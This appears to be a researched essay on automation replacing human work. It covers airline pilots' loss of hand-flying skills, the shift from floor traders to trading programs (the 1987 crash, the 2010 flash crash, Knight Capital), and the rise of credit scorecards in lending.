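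The two groups gave very similar answers, although the later group had more than twice as much experience on the aircraft. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the 1998 pilots averaged 3.43 on a statement that they were concerned about losing their flying skills through too much automation. More of them strongly agreed than did the pilots in Wiener's study. They were still positive about automation. They averaged 3.84 on a statement that they used it mainly because it helped them get the job done, but only 2.38 on one that they used it mainly because the company wanted them to.

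Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were more comfortable with automation and reported fewer surprises and errors. But Hutchins and colleagues do not list concern about skills among the attitudes that varied significantly with those hours. Pilots could apparently grow used to automation and rely on it willingly while still worrying about its effect on their skills.

In other surveys, many pilots said their flying skills had already declined. In an Australian government survey published in 1998, 43% of pilots said their manual skills had declined since they moved to advanced aircraft. Of the 30 US airline pilots in Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. The questions and samples differ too much to show a trend.

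### The skill-loss loop

If pilots are right about this, skill loss can feed on itself. Automation leaves less flying to do by hand, so pilots get less practice and their skills weaken. Weaker skills make hand-flying riskier and less comfortable, so pilots and airlines use the automation more, which reduces practice again. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this loop than for others.

Casner and colleagues ran the best-known test of what happens without practice. They put 16 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each, with a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice. The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, and then on raw data. Separately, they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, something none of them had recently practised.

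| Skill | Task without automation | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hand control | Stay on course during arrival | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Hand control | Stay within 10 knots of the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Hand control | Stay within 300 feet of the assigned altitude during arrival | 5 of 48 (10%) |
| Navigation | Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Navigation | Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 (44%) |
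| Navigation | Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 (38%) |

Pilots still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. Even with the autopilot on, they missed 4 of 48 speed targets and 1 of 48 altitude targets during arrival, and the differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. The main exception came when pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away. In those busy moments, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

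The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight, and only one completed the navigation test without an error. Nearly all could still tune and fly to a radio beacon, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

The researchers also secretly turned off the system that warns of instrument failures, then made three instruments fail. Pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong, but often did not find out what. When one altimeter gave a false reading, 5 of the 16 pilots did not check it against the others, and all 5 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

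Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose these skills if they stop following what the computer is doing. During the flights, they asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the flight management computer on, compared with 5% without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Inattention on ordinary flights may have worn down their skills, or inattentive pilots may make more mistakes in any test.

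The experiment was small, and it didn't measure the same pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so some of the errors may have been there all along. A 1971 experiment supports the general pattern, though. After four months without flying, its pilots had kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the aircraft. The 747 pilots had all learned to fly by hand thoroughly before they came to rely on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand control may not hold for pilots who train with less hand-flying.

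Gillen found weaker hand control than the 747 study did. A qualified examiner graded his 30 pilots on five manoeuvres, which they flew on raw data without a briefing. On a scale where 4 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence, average scores ranged from 3.2 for takeoffs to just under 2.4 for holding patterns, in which an aircraft circles while it waits. The findings probably differ partly because Casner and colleagues counted only fairly large deviations as errors in the 747 study. Holding patterns also take a lot of mental work, so the lowest score fits the 747 results.

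### Long-haul and short-haul pilots

If lack of practice weakens skills, long-haul pilots should be worse at hand-flying than short-haul pilots. Both groups fly about the same number of hours in a month, but Gillen notes that a short-haul pilot may make 12 to 15 takeoffs and landings in 20 hours of flying, compared with about two for a long-haul pilot.

Gillen found no significant difference between the 18 pilots of smaller, narrowbody aircraft and the 12 pilots of large, widebody ones. With so few pilots, he could easily have missed a real difference. The widebody pilots also had more experience with older aircraft, which may have made up for their lack of recent practice.

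In a larger 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach on raw data in a simulator. Long-haul pilots did follow the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. This is stronger evidence than the smaller study provides, and it means decades of experience do not fully protect a skill that pilots seldom use.

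There is less evidence for the last step of the loop, from weaker skill to more automation. A pilot who examined colleagues for the FAA told the Transportation Department's auditors that most of those colleagues turn on the autopilot as early as possible during tests, to reduce the chance of a mistake. That fits the trust experiments, in which people relied on a machine more when they had less confidence in themselves. But Gillen's pilots were overconfident. None disagreed with a statement that they could fly a set of difficult manoeuvres on raw data, and then they scored below standard. Pilots who do not realise how much skill they have lost have no reason to compensate by using the autopilot more.

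Airlines may therefore matter more than pilots at this step. Two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" surroundings, but its managers told the auditors that their pilots rarely if ever flew there.

There is also a limit to how far this loop can weaken hand-flying, because pilots still take off by hand, make most landings themselves and have to pass regular simulator tests. Their skill probably settles at whatever level this compulsory practice supports.

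### Two accidents

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers no longer had the data they needed to protect the aircraft from stalling. The captain was on a rest break. One of the two copilots pulled the nose up and mostly kept it up, even as the stall warning sounded. The aircraft fell into the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found several causes, including that the copilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude.

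On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather. The pilots let it get too low and too slow, and it hit a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. One pilot said he had thought the autothrottle was maintaining speed, but it was in a mode that did not control speed. US investigators noted that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights.

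In the Air France accident, the automation stopped and the pilots had to do a task they had not practised. At San Francisco, the Asiana crew relied on a function that was not working as they believed. Better hand-flying might have helped both crews, but the Asiana crew also needed to understand the autothrottle and watch the airspeed.

### The advice to fly by hand

The FAA had begun to respond before the Asiana crash. In January 2013 it issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, on ordinary flights and in training. That September a working group from government and industry reported that pilots had developed several weaknesses, including poorer manual skills and too much reliance on automation. The group had studied 26 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which automation played a part, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Is automation eroding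 pilots’ skills?* (2013). It recommended standards for maintaining manual skills, with opportunities to practice.

In November 2013 the FAA followed with a binding training rule, although airlines did not have to comply until 2019. US airline pilots must now practise certain tasks by hand in a simulator, including arrivals and departures, slow flight, stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings.

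The alert was only advice. Three years later, in 2016, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not checked whether hand-flying had increased and had no way to measure how often pilots flew by hand. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend hand-flying. The FAA replied that its new training rule dealt with the problem, but the auditors were not satisfied and left their recommendation open.

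In 2019 the assembly of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, received a paper calling for member states to reduce pilots' dependency on automation and for recommendations on keeping up manual skills. Massy-Beresford and Broderick reported in *ICAO Study* that an ICAO working group later found that many pilots relied too much on automated systems and lacked basic hand-flying skills. The group blamed a lack of training and guidance to match the new technology.

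Hand-flying on ordinary flights probably did not rise much. The auditors expected opportunities for it to shrink further as more airports adopted automated procedures, and those procedures and the rules on spacing at altitude had more influence than a voluntary alert. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reported that in 2025, twelve years after the alert, the presenter of a global pilot survey was still calling for airline policies that would allow manual practice. None of this evidence measures how much pilots hand-fly, and some airlines may have changed a good deal. But there is no sign that the two accidents reduced the autopilot's share of flying, so that share appears to rise without falling back.

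Compulsory practice in simulators did increase. It can preserve pilots' skills without reducing their reliance on automation during passenger flights, and it lets them rehearse a stall without endangering anyone. Its value for unexpected failures is less certain. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures each time.

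Pilots who follow the advice to fly by hand may also be practising the wrong skill. The 747 pilots had retained hand control better than their other skills, and a pilot who turns off the autopilot but follows the flight director gets no practice at navigation or diagnosing failures. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practise those tasks directly, possibly on ordinary computers, and follow the automation's work more actively. They are unsure how well pilots can do the latter, because people find it hard to pay attention to a system that seldom fails.

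### The safety record

Flying became far safer over the same decades. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying in an airline accident or attack was one in 350,000 per boarding from 1968 to 1977 and one in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, a fall of about 97%. Automation helped by flying more precisely and reducing pilots' workload. Better engines, collision and terrain warnings, weather forecasts and crew training also helped, and nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

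The improvement does not show that skill loss is harmless. Weak hand-flying matters only on the rare flights when automation fails or confuses the crew. If such flights become rarer, total deaths can fall even if pilots handle each one less well. Automation could also have made flying safer overall while leaving some avoidable accidents, possibly including Air France 447.

It is difficult for an airline to decide how much hand-flying its pilots should do, because practice on a passenger flight carries a small risk that day, while the benefit may come years later, or never for that particular pilot. The 26 accidents that the FAA's working group studied are a partial count of those in which pilots and automation failed together. There is no matching count of the accidents that automation prevented, so the record is not enough to determine how much hand-flying on ordinary flights would be best.

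## Trading: how competition on speed took execution away from people

Prices on a modern stock exchange can change many times before a person has read one, so firms that compete at that speed have to leave the buying and selling to programs. Airline pilots can usually take back control if they dislike what the autopilot is doing, but traders seldom have time to intervene.

Trading involves deciding what to buy or sell, how to execute the order, and when to stop because a strategy is losing money or the market is no longer working properly. Executing an order means choosing the moment, price, size and exchange. Programs took over execution first and most fully. People still make many investment decisions and set most of the limits at which trading stops automatically.

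In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders. High-frequency trading is its fastest form, in which firms trade with their own money and often hold shares for only seconds.

### Why slow traders lose money

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Market makers are firms that post a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it, and they earn the difference. If news changes what the share is worth, the posted price, or quote, becomes stale. The first trader to react can trade at the old price if their order arrives before the market maker withdraws the quote.

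Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 or sell 1,000 at $100.01. An ordinary trade earns a cent a share, or $10. Then good news raises the share's value to $100.10. A faster trader buys 1,000 shares at the old price of $100.01, and the market maker loses 9 cents on each, or $90, which takes nine ordinary trades to earn back.

Suppose this market maker does 500 ordinary trades a day and the share's value jumps 100 times a day, by 10 cents each time. People need about a fifth of a second to react to even a simple signal, while a program can react in less than a thousandth of a second.

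| Market maker | Ordinary trades | Losses on stale quotes | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who never cancels in time | +$5,000 | −$9,000 | −$4,000 |
| Program that cancels in time on 90 of 100 jumps | +$5,000 | −$900 | +$4,100 |

The person could make a profit on the same trades by quoting 2 cents either side of the share's value instead of 1. But ordinary investors would then go to the program for its better price, leaving the person mainly with the trades that lose money. Market makers therefore have to use a program or find other work, even if they think it is badly designed and don't trust it.

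Trading programs also compete with each other on speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. Their prices moved together almost perfectly over an hour but hardly at all over a millisecond, so a fast trader could profit from a brief price gap by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. Competition shortened the typical gap from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

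Being as fast as everyone else is not enough either. If ten firms are equally fast and one of them has a stale quote, the other nine all try to trade against it, and the owner cancels in time only about one time in ten. Market makers therefore charge investors a little more to cover the losses, and every firm has a reason to spend money on getting faster.

Budish and colleagues argue that the exchanges' rules create this race. They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them in one auction, so that firms compete on price rather than arrival time. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long held auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Even if exchanges adopted the proposal, people would not regain their old jobs, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react.

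The argument is weaker for investment decisions. A pension fund that plans to hold a stock for ten years loses little by taking another day to decide. But once the fund decides to buy half a million shares, it has to compete with fast traders who will raise their prices if they notice the order. So the fund gives the order to a program that splits it into small pieces. Competition on speed can therefore lead investors to automate the execution of their orders even when they are in no hurry to trade.

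### Order routing and portfolio insurance

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began routing small orders electronically in 1976 through its Designated Order Turnaround (DOT) system. The system sent orders from brokers to the specialist, the person on the trading floor who ran the market in a particular stock. At first it replaced only the messengers who had carried paper slips across the floor.

By 1987, if a specialist did not report a trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it at a reference price (Carlson, 2007, *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*). If nobody else had taken the other side, the specialist had to. A specialist who was too busy to respond had in effect accepted the order, much like an operator who fails to veto an automatic system in time. A 1984 upgrade to the system had also made it easy to sell a whole basket of stocks at once, which made a new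 kind of investment rule practical on a large scale.

That rule was portfolio insurance, which was meant to stop a fund from falling below a chosen value. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fund has $100 million and a floor of $85 million, and it always holds stocks worth four times the gap between the two. The gap is $15 million, so the fund holds $60 million in stocks and $40 million in cash. If stocks fall 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the gap shrinks to $9 million. The rule now allows only $36 million in stocks. The fund still has $54 million in stocks, so it must sell $18 million, a third of its holding, while the market is falling.

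Commercial programs used more complicated formulas, but they also sold after prices fell and bought after prices rose. Most sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index, because this was cheaper than selling the stocks. People had handed part of the decision about what to own to formulas, but they still ran the models only periodically and traded in batches.

The rule works only if the fund can sell as prices fall. If stocks in the example fell by more than 25% before the fund could trade, its value would drop below its floor. Rubinstein (1988), who helped invent portfolio insurance, wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that the strategy needed low trading costs and prices that moved without sudden gaps. Funds using it also needed buyers. In Derivatives Strategy's *Portfolio Insurance Revisited* (2000), he recalled that he and his co-inventor Hayne Leland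 had wondered in 1976 what would happen if everybody wanted to use it.

By 1987 many investors used portfolio insurance. Estimates of the assets it covered range from at least $55 billion to $100 billion. Cox (1988), *An American Perspective on the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, gives the lower figure, which comes from a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A long-standing critic of the strategy cited the higher one at the 2000 roundtable. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the presidential task force on the crash gives $60 billion to $90 billion. All of these amounts are small compared with the roughly $3 trillion value of NYSE stocks, but a large part of the insured assets was due to be sold at the same time.

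### The crash of 1987 and its aftermath

The S&P 500 fell more than 9% in the week ending Friday 16 October 1987. By then, portfolio insurers had sold less than their models required, and some other investors sold early because they expected the insurers to sell more. On Monday the index fell about 20%, and futures on it fell 29%.

How much of this was due to portfolio insurance is still disputed, partly because the published shares of trading measure different things. Cox put the insurers' direct stock sales at 6.4% of NYSE volume that Monday, or 14.7% including index arbitrage, in which traders buy futures and sell the matching stocks when their prices diverge. But Ruder (1988), then the SEC's chairman, said in *October Recollections* that the two strategies made up 30% to 65% of NYSE volume in S&P 500 stocks during certain critical periods. In the futures market, the Presidential Task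 Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) attributed to portfolio insurers over 40% of volume, excluding trades that floor traders made for themselves. In the futures regulator's data, as reported in *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, portfolio insurers accounted for 12% to 24% of selling in S&P 500 futures.

Shiller (1988) doubted that the invention of portfolio insurance mattered so much. In *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, he reported that 10.2% of the institutions he surveyed had some policy of selling to limit losses, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Investors had long sold when prices fell, and some of the insured funds might have done so without a computer. Markets also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used the strategy. The strategy probably made the American fall faster and deeper, but there is no good reason to think it was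 the whole cause.

Secrecy may have made the 1987 crash worse. Leland and Gennotte later built a model, described in Jacobs (1997), *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets*, in which insured assets worth 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if other investors did not know the selling was coming, but only a 1% fall if they did. Leland had an interest in showing the strategy could be made safe, but the result helps explain how automatic selling, based on no new information, can frighten people who assume the seller knows something. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, uses 1987 as its main example of a model whose use changed the market in ways that broke the model's own assumptions.

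Providers of portfolio insurance then lost customers, according to reports that Cox noted in July 1988. In May of that year, the Los Angeles Times' *Portfolio Insurance Firm's Records Saved* reported that the leading provider, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, had not yet recovered from its loss of business. Neither source gave a figure for the decline. In 1992 the firm launched a fund that packaged similar protection into tradable shares. The firm had hoped for $2 billion but got $1 billion in commitments, and the fund ended after three years.

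The technique behind portfolio insurance survived much better than the product. Many institutions turned to put options, contracts that pay out if the market falls. The dealers who sold them often hedged their risk by trading as the market moved, which is essentially what portfolio insurers had done. Funds had stopped delegating these trading decisions to portfolio insurance programs, but dealers ran similar programs on their behalf.

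Electronic order routing, by contrast, expanded after the crash. On Tuesday 20 October, the NYSE barred index arbitrage traders from using DOT. It later ran a six-month trial that limited their access after large price moves, but let it expire in October 1988. Meanwhile, exchanges and regulators had decided that the systems had too little capacity, and the NYSE expanded its own to handle 600 million shares in a day, about the volume that had overwhelmed them, and planned for a billion.

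They also adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a large fall. Under the 1988 version, markets would close for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 250 points in a day, and for two more hours if it then fell another 150. People would no longer have to decide during a panic whether to halt trading. When the SEC's chairman had mentioned a possible halt on the day of the crash, traders who feared being locked in had rushed to sell.

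### The New York floor moves to the screen

Specialists and brokers on the floor executed most NYSE orders until the mid-2000s, even with electronic routing. Between late 2006 and early 2007, the exchange introduced its Hybrid Market, which let computers execute most orders without a specialist.

A change in the law had left the NYSE little choice. US rules had long protected the best price by discouraging brokers from trading at a worse one elsewhere. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and brought into force in 2007, protected only prices that a computer could accept immediately. Other markets could now ignore a better price on the NYSE floor if getting it meant waiting for a person.

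According to SEC figures published in 2010, the NYSE took an average of 10.1 seconds to execute a small order in January 2005 and 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, its share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 79% to 25% as electronic rivals took its business. The specialists became "designated market makers" in 2008, and they too now rely on programs for most of their quotes. The shift from routing orders electronically to executing most of them electronically took about thirty years, with the last step taking only a few months.

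### What floor traders still contributed

The NYSE kept a smaller floor, and the pandemic tested its value in 2020. The exchange closed the floor on 23 March and partly reopened it on 26 May, while electronic trading continued throughout.

Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared stocks that lost their floor traders with a control group, before and after the closure, to separate its effect from the pandemic's disruption of prices everywhere. They found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened in the affected stocks and that prices became less accurate. Pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch works. He says this is because people on the floor pass on information that electronic orders do not carry, and because clients can let a broker use some judgment. Evidence from two partial reopenings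 also pointed to the value of meeting in person.

Hu and Murphy's *Vestigial Tails?* (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the closing auction, which sets the day's final prices and at the time accounted for over 10% of trading. It found that the NYSE's auctions were worse than those of its all-electronic rival Nasdaq, and that the NYSE's auctions improved when its floor closed. Floor brokers normally have almost exclusive access to the auction in its last ten minutes, so part of their value to clients may come from a privilege the exchange's rules give them.

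The two findings can both be right, since people may help during the day and hinder trading at the close. The NYSE published its own study in favour of floor traders, but it sells access to the floor. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, a reprinted Reuters article, reported that the exchange had lost little market share while the floor was shut. An error increase of 2% to 6% is worth avoiding, but it is modest for a market that had just sent all its floor traders home during some of the most volatile trading in decades.

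### How much of the market is high-frequency trading?

In 2009, the research firm TABB Group estimated that high-frequency trading accounted for 73% of US stock trading. It later put the share for that year at 61%. Many websites still repeat the 73% figure as if it described all algorithmic trading today.

High-frequency trading is only one kind of algorithmic trading. A pension fund that uses a program to spread a purchase over an afternoon is also trading algorithmically, though not at high frequency. The algorithmic share of trading must therefore be higher than the high-frequency share. It is also harder to estimate, because analysts can list high-frequency firms but cannot easily tell which of a fund's orders a person placed by hand.

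| Estimate | Market | High-frequency share |
|---|---|---|
| TABB Group, for 2009 | US shares | 61% |
| Aite Group, for 2009 | US shares | 60–65% |
| TABB Group, for 2012 | US shares | 51% |
| Aite Group, some years after the peak | US shares | 48–50% |
| Markets Media, for 2025 (includes other non-bank market makers) | US shares | Close to 45% |

The TABB figures appear in WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*, which also mentions a newspaper's conflicting claim of 70% from the same week. The Aite figures are from Markets Media's *Spotlight on HFT Dims*, and the latest estimate is from the same outlet's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined*. The estimates are fairly consistent, with the share peaking around 2009 at a little over 60% and then settling near half. The 2025 figure covers a broader group of firms, so the share of high-frequency firms alone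 may have fallen a little further.

For Europe, WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives a range of 24% to 43%. The EU's markets regulator calculated both figures in 2014 from the same trading data. The lower figure covers firms whose main business is high-frequency trading. The higher figure covers any firm that changes or cancels its orders very quickly, including some large banks. The 19-point gap between the two definitions is larger than the whole decline in the American figures since 2009.

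### Slower markets

If speed forces people out, automation should be most complete where many traders compete over the same standard product. Futures allow a good comparison because one regulator, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, collected figures for many products at once. It found that from late 2012 to late 2014, an automated system was on at least one side of almost 80% of trading in currency futures but only 38% in agricultural futures. Both figures include trades between a program and a person, so they overstate the programs' share of all buying and selling.

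The bond market has the same split. US agencies that investigated a sudden price swing in October 2014 found that specialised trading firms, most of them automated, did more than half the trading in ten-year Treasury notes on the electronic platforms that dealers use to trade with each other. Corporate bonds trade much more slowly. A large company may have dozens of different bonds, many of which do not trade on a given day, so there is often no current quote for traders to compete over. Dealers and investors still negotiate many of the larger trades by telephone or electronic chat.

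A 2020 report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, estimated that execution algorithms handled 10% to 20% of currency trading for immediate delivery. This estimate is not comparable with the stock-market figures above, because it covers programs that carry out an order on an investor's behalf but leaves out those that banks and trading firms use to set their own prices.

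In Indian equity futures and options, the country's market regulator found that algorithmic trading generated 97% of foreign investors' profits and 96% of the profits of firms trading with their own money in the year to March 2024. Most individual traders lost money. Some would have lost it to skilled human professionals too, but the figures are what one would expect if faster traders profit at the expense of slower ones.

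### When the programs went wrong

On 6 May 2010, the US fund manager Waddell & Reed set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm's managers had decided what to sell but left the timing to the program, which was instructed only to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Many firms' systems then withdrew from the market, and the Dow fell about 1,000 points from its previous close, then regained most of the loss within about twenty minutes. Some shares briefly traded for a penny.

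The Chicago exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds under a rule that people had written earlier, and futures prices then began to recover. In 1987, by contrast, officials had spent two days discussing whether to stop the market.

The two US regulators that investigated the flash crash put much of the blame on how the sale interacted with high-frequency trading. The exchange disputed that the sale was the cause. In 2015, prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the fall by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. None of these explanations requires a malfunction, and Waddell & Reed's program followed its instructions.

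Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million when its trading program malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The firm started using new software that day, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. On that server, an instruction meant for the new code switched on an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The server then sent out orders without recognising that earlier ones had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

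Knight's staff had chances to stop the error. Before the market opened, the firm's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned it, but nobody acted on them because the firm did not treat such messages as alarms. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the program kept running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers too.

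### Limits set in advance

After the flash crash, US exchanges began halting individual stocks that moved too far in five minutes. In 2013 they replaced these halts with moving price bands, outside which a stock cannot trade. The market-wide circuit breakers also changed, and now halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. They halted trading four times in March 2020.

Other controls apply to the firms themselves. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block those that exceed preset limits. Knight was already subject to the rule, and in 2013 became the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. Brokers and exchanges have since made more use of kill switches, which cancel a firm's orders and block new ones. European rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018. A kill switch would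 have let Knight's staff stop the losses before looking for the cause.

With these controls, people set limits on trading instead of approving each order. They decide how large an order may be, how much a program may lose and how far a price may move. They may have days to think about those limits, but they have to anticipate failures, and Knight had not considered that one server might be running different software from the rest.

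### Did automated trading fall?

High-frequency trading volume fell more steeply after 2009 than its percentage of all trading did. Americans traded about 9.8 billion shares a day in 2009 and 6.4 billion in 2012. According to TABB, high-frequency trading accounted for 61% of volume in 2009 and 51% in 2012, so it fell from about 6 billion shares a day to 3.3 billion, a drop of nearly half.

It has since more than recovered. According to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*, average volume rose 44.6% in 2025 to 17.6 billion shares a day. If high-frequency firms and other non-bank market makers had 45% of that, they traded about 7.9 billion shares a day. The comparison is rough, because the 2025 group is broader and a boom in very cheap stocks can inflate share volume.

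The fastest firms' share of execution has levelled off. Markets became calmer after the financial crisis, which left fewer price changes to profit from, and more firms were competing for them. The timing does not suggest that traders lost faith in automation after the flash crash. People did not take the work back either, since the banks and funds that made up the rest of the market were also using programs to execute their orders. Knight, too weak to continue alone, merged in 2013 with Getco, a high-frequency firm. The shift from people to programs in execution therefore looks one-way.

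### Machines that choose the investments

People have handed over the choice of investments more slowly, and much of that change needed no artificial intelligence. An index fund buys whatever is in a published list, such as the S&P 500, so its managers do not judge individual companies. The first index fund for ordinary American investors opened in 1976, the same year as DOT, but US index funds did not hold more money than funds run by stock-pickers until around the end of 2023. Investors moved to index funds for their low fees, since speed makes little difference to a long-term investment.

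Newer AI systems can read company reports and recommend shares, but firms seem reluctant to let them act alone. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey also covered uses such as fraud checks and insurance, so the figure for investment decisions could be higher or lower.

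Private investors have fewer rules to follow. The trading platform eToro surveyed 11,000 of them in 2025, and 19% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT to choose or change their investments, up from 13% a year earlier. That figure would include both people who reject most of a chatbot's ideas and people who buy whatever it suggests.

In October 2025 a start-up called Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human help. Two had made money after just over two weeks, and the other four had each lost 30% or more. One short run with borrowed money in a volatile market is a poor test of skill, and developers have since released much stronger models.

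## Lending: how credit scores became part of contracts and law

Lenders came to rely heavily on credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to repay. They did so without having to race each other as trading firms do, since mortgage applicants can wait days for an answer. Lenders adopted them partly because scores saved money. In the US mortgage market, the companies that buy loans from lenders began asking for scores and supplying software to approve loans. US law also made a statistical score easier to defend than a loan officer's opinion.

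### How a scorecard works

A scorecard awards points for facts about an applicant and adds them up. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* (Avery, Bostic and colleagues, 1996) explains how analysts build one. They sort past borrowers into those who paid on time and those who did not, then work out which facts in the borrowers' earlier records best separate the two groups. One bank's scorecard had ten items, including income, time at the current address and the number of payments made 30 to 60 days late.

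Lenders often set the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. Suppose that at 600 points, 30 borrowers repay for every one who doesn't, and that every 20 points doubles those odds. Then

**odds of repayment = 30 × 2^((score − 600) ÷ 20)**

| Score | Odds of repayment | Borrowers who fail to repay |
|---|---|---|
| 568 | About 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6% |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3% |
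| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |

A lender that earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $1,000 on each default breaks even at repayment odds of 10 to 1. The odds at a score of 600 are 30 to 1, and they fall to 10 to 1 about 32 points lower, so the lender sets its cut-off near 568.

The odds of repayment at each score can change. If a recession cut the odds at 600 from 30:1 to 10:1, this lender would have to raise its cut-off from 568 to 600. The scorecard might still rank applicants as well as before, but the old cut-off would let in too many people who could not repay.

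### Two kinds of override

Approving someone below the cut-off is a low-side override, and refusing someone above it is a high-side override. An underwriter, the employee who judges applications, might approve a low scorer whose missed payments all date from a past illness. This example is from the San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), a collection of views from lenders, academics and campaigners, in which a contributor from the bank Wells Fargo wrote that frequent overrides may mean the score leaves out something important and needs rebuilding.

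Overrides also carry a legal risk, because staff may make exceptions more readily for some groups than for others. The collection mentions a case against Deposit Guaranty, a lender that had favoured non-minority applicants in its overrides. One campaigner distrusted credit scores but still wanted only a few senior staff to be able to overrule them.

Many scoring systems approve the clear cases and refer the rest to a person without refusing anyone, so a person who approves a referred application is not overriding the system. The mortgage insurer MGIC used such a system in the mid-1990s. According to Avery and colleagues, it approved about 30% of applications and left the rest to underwriters.

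### From instalment loans to credit cards

The economist David Durand published one of the first statistical studies of consumer credit in 1941. He compared about 7,200 good and bad instalment loans and showed that a formula could help tell them apart. Few lenders adopted it. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded the company now known as FICO. Two years later they wrote to 50 large lenders offering to explain their scoring system, and only one replied.

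Credit cards suited scoring much better. A card issuer had to judge huge numbers of applications for small amounts and could not afford to have an experienced person study each one. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, by Collins, Harvey and Nigro, adds that consumer loans were fairly alike and that lenders had plenty of data on how earlier borrowers had performed.

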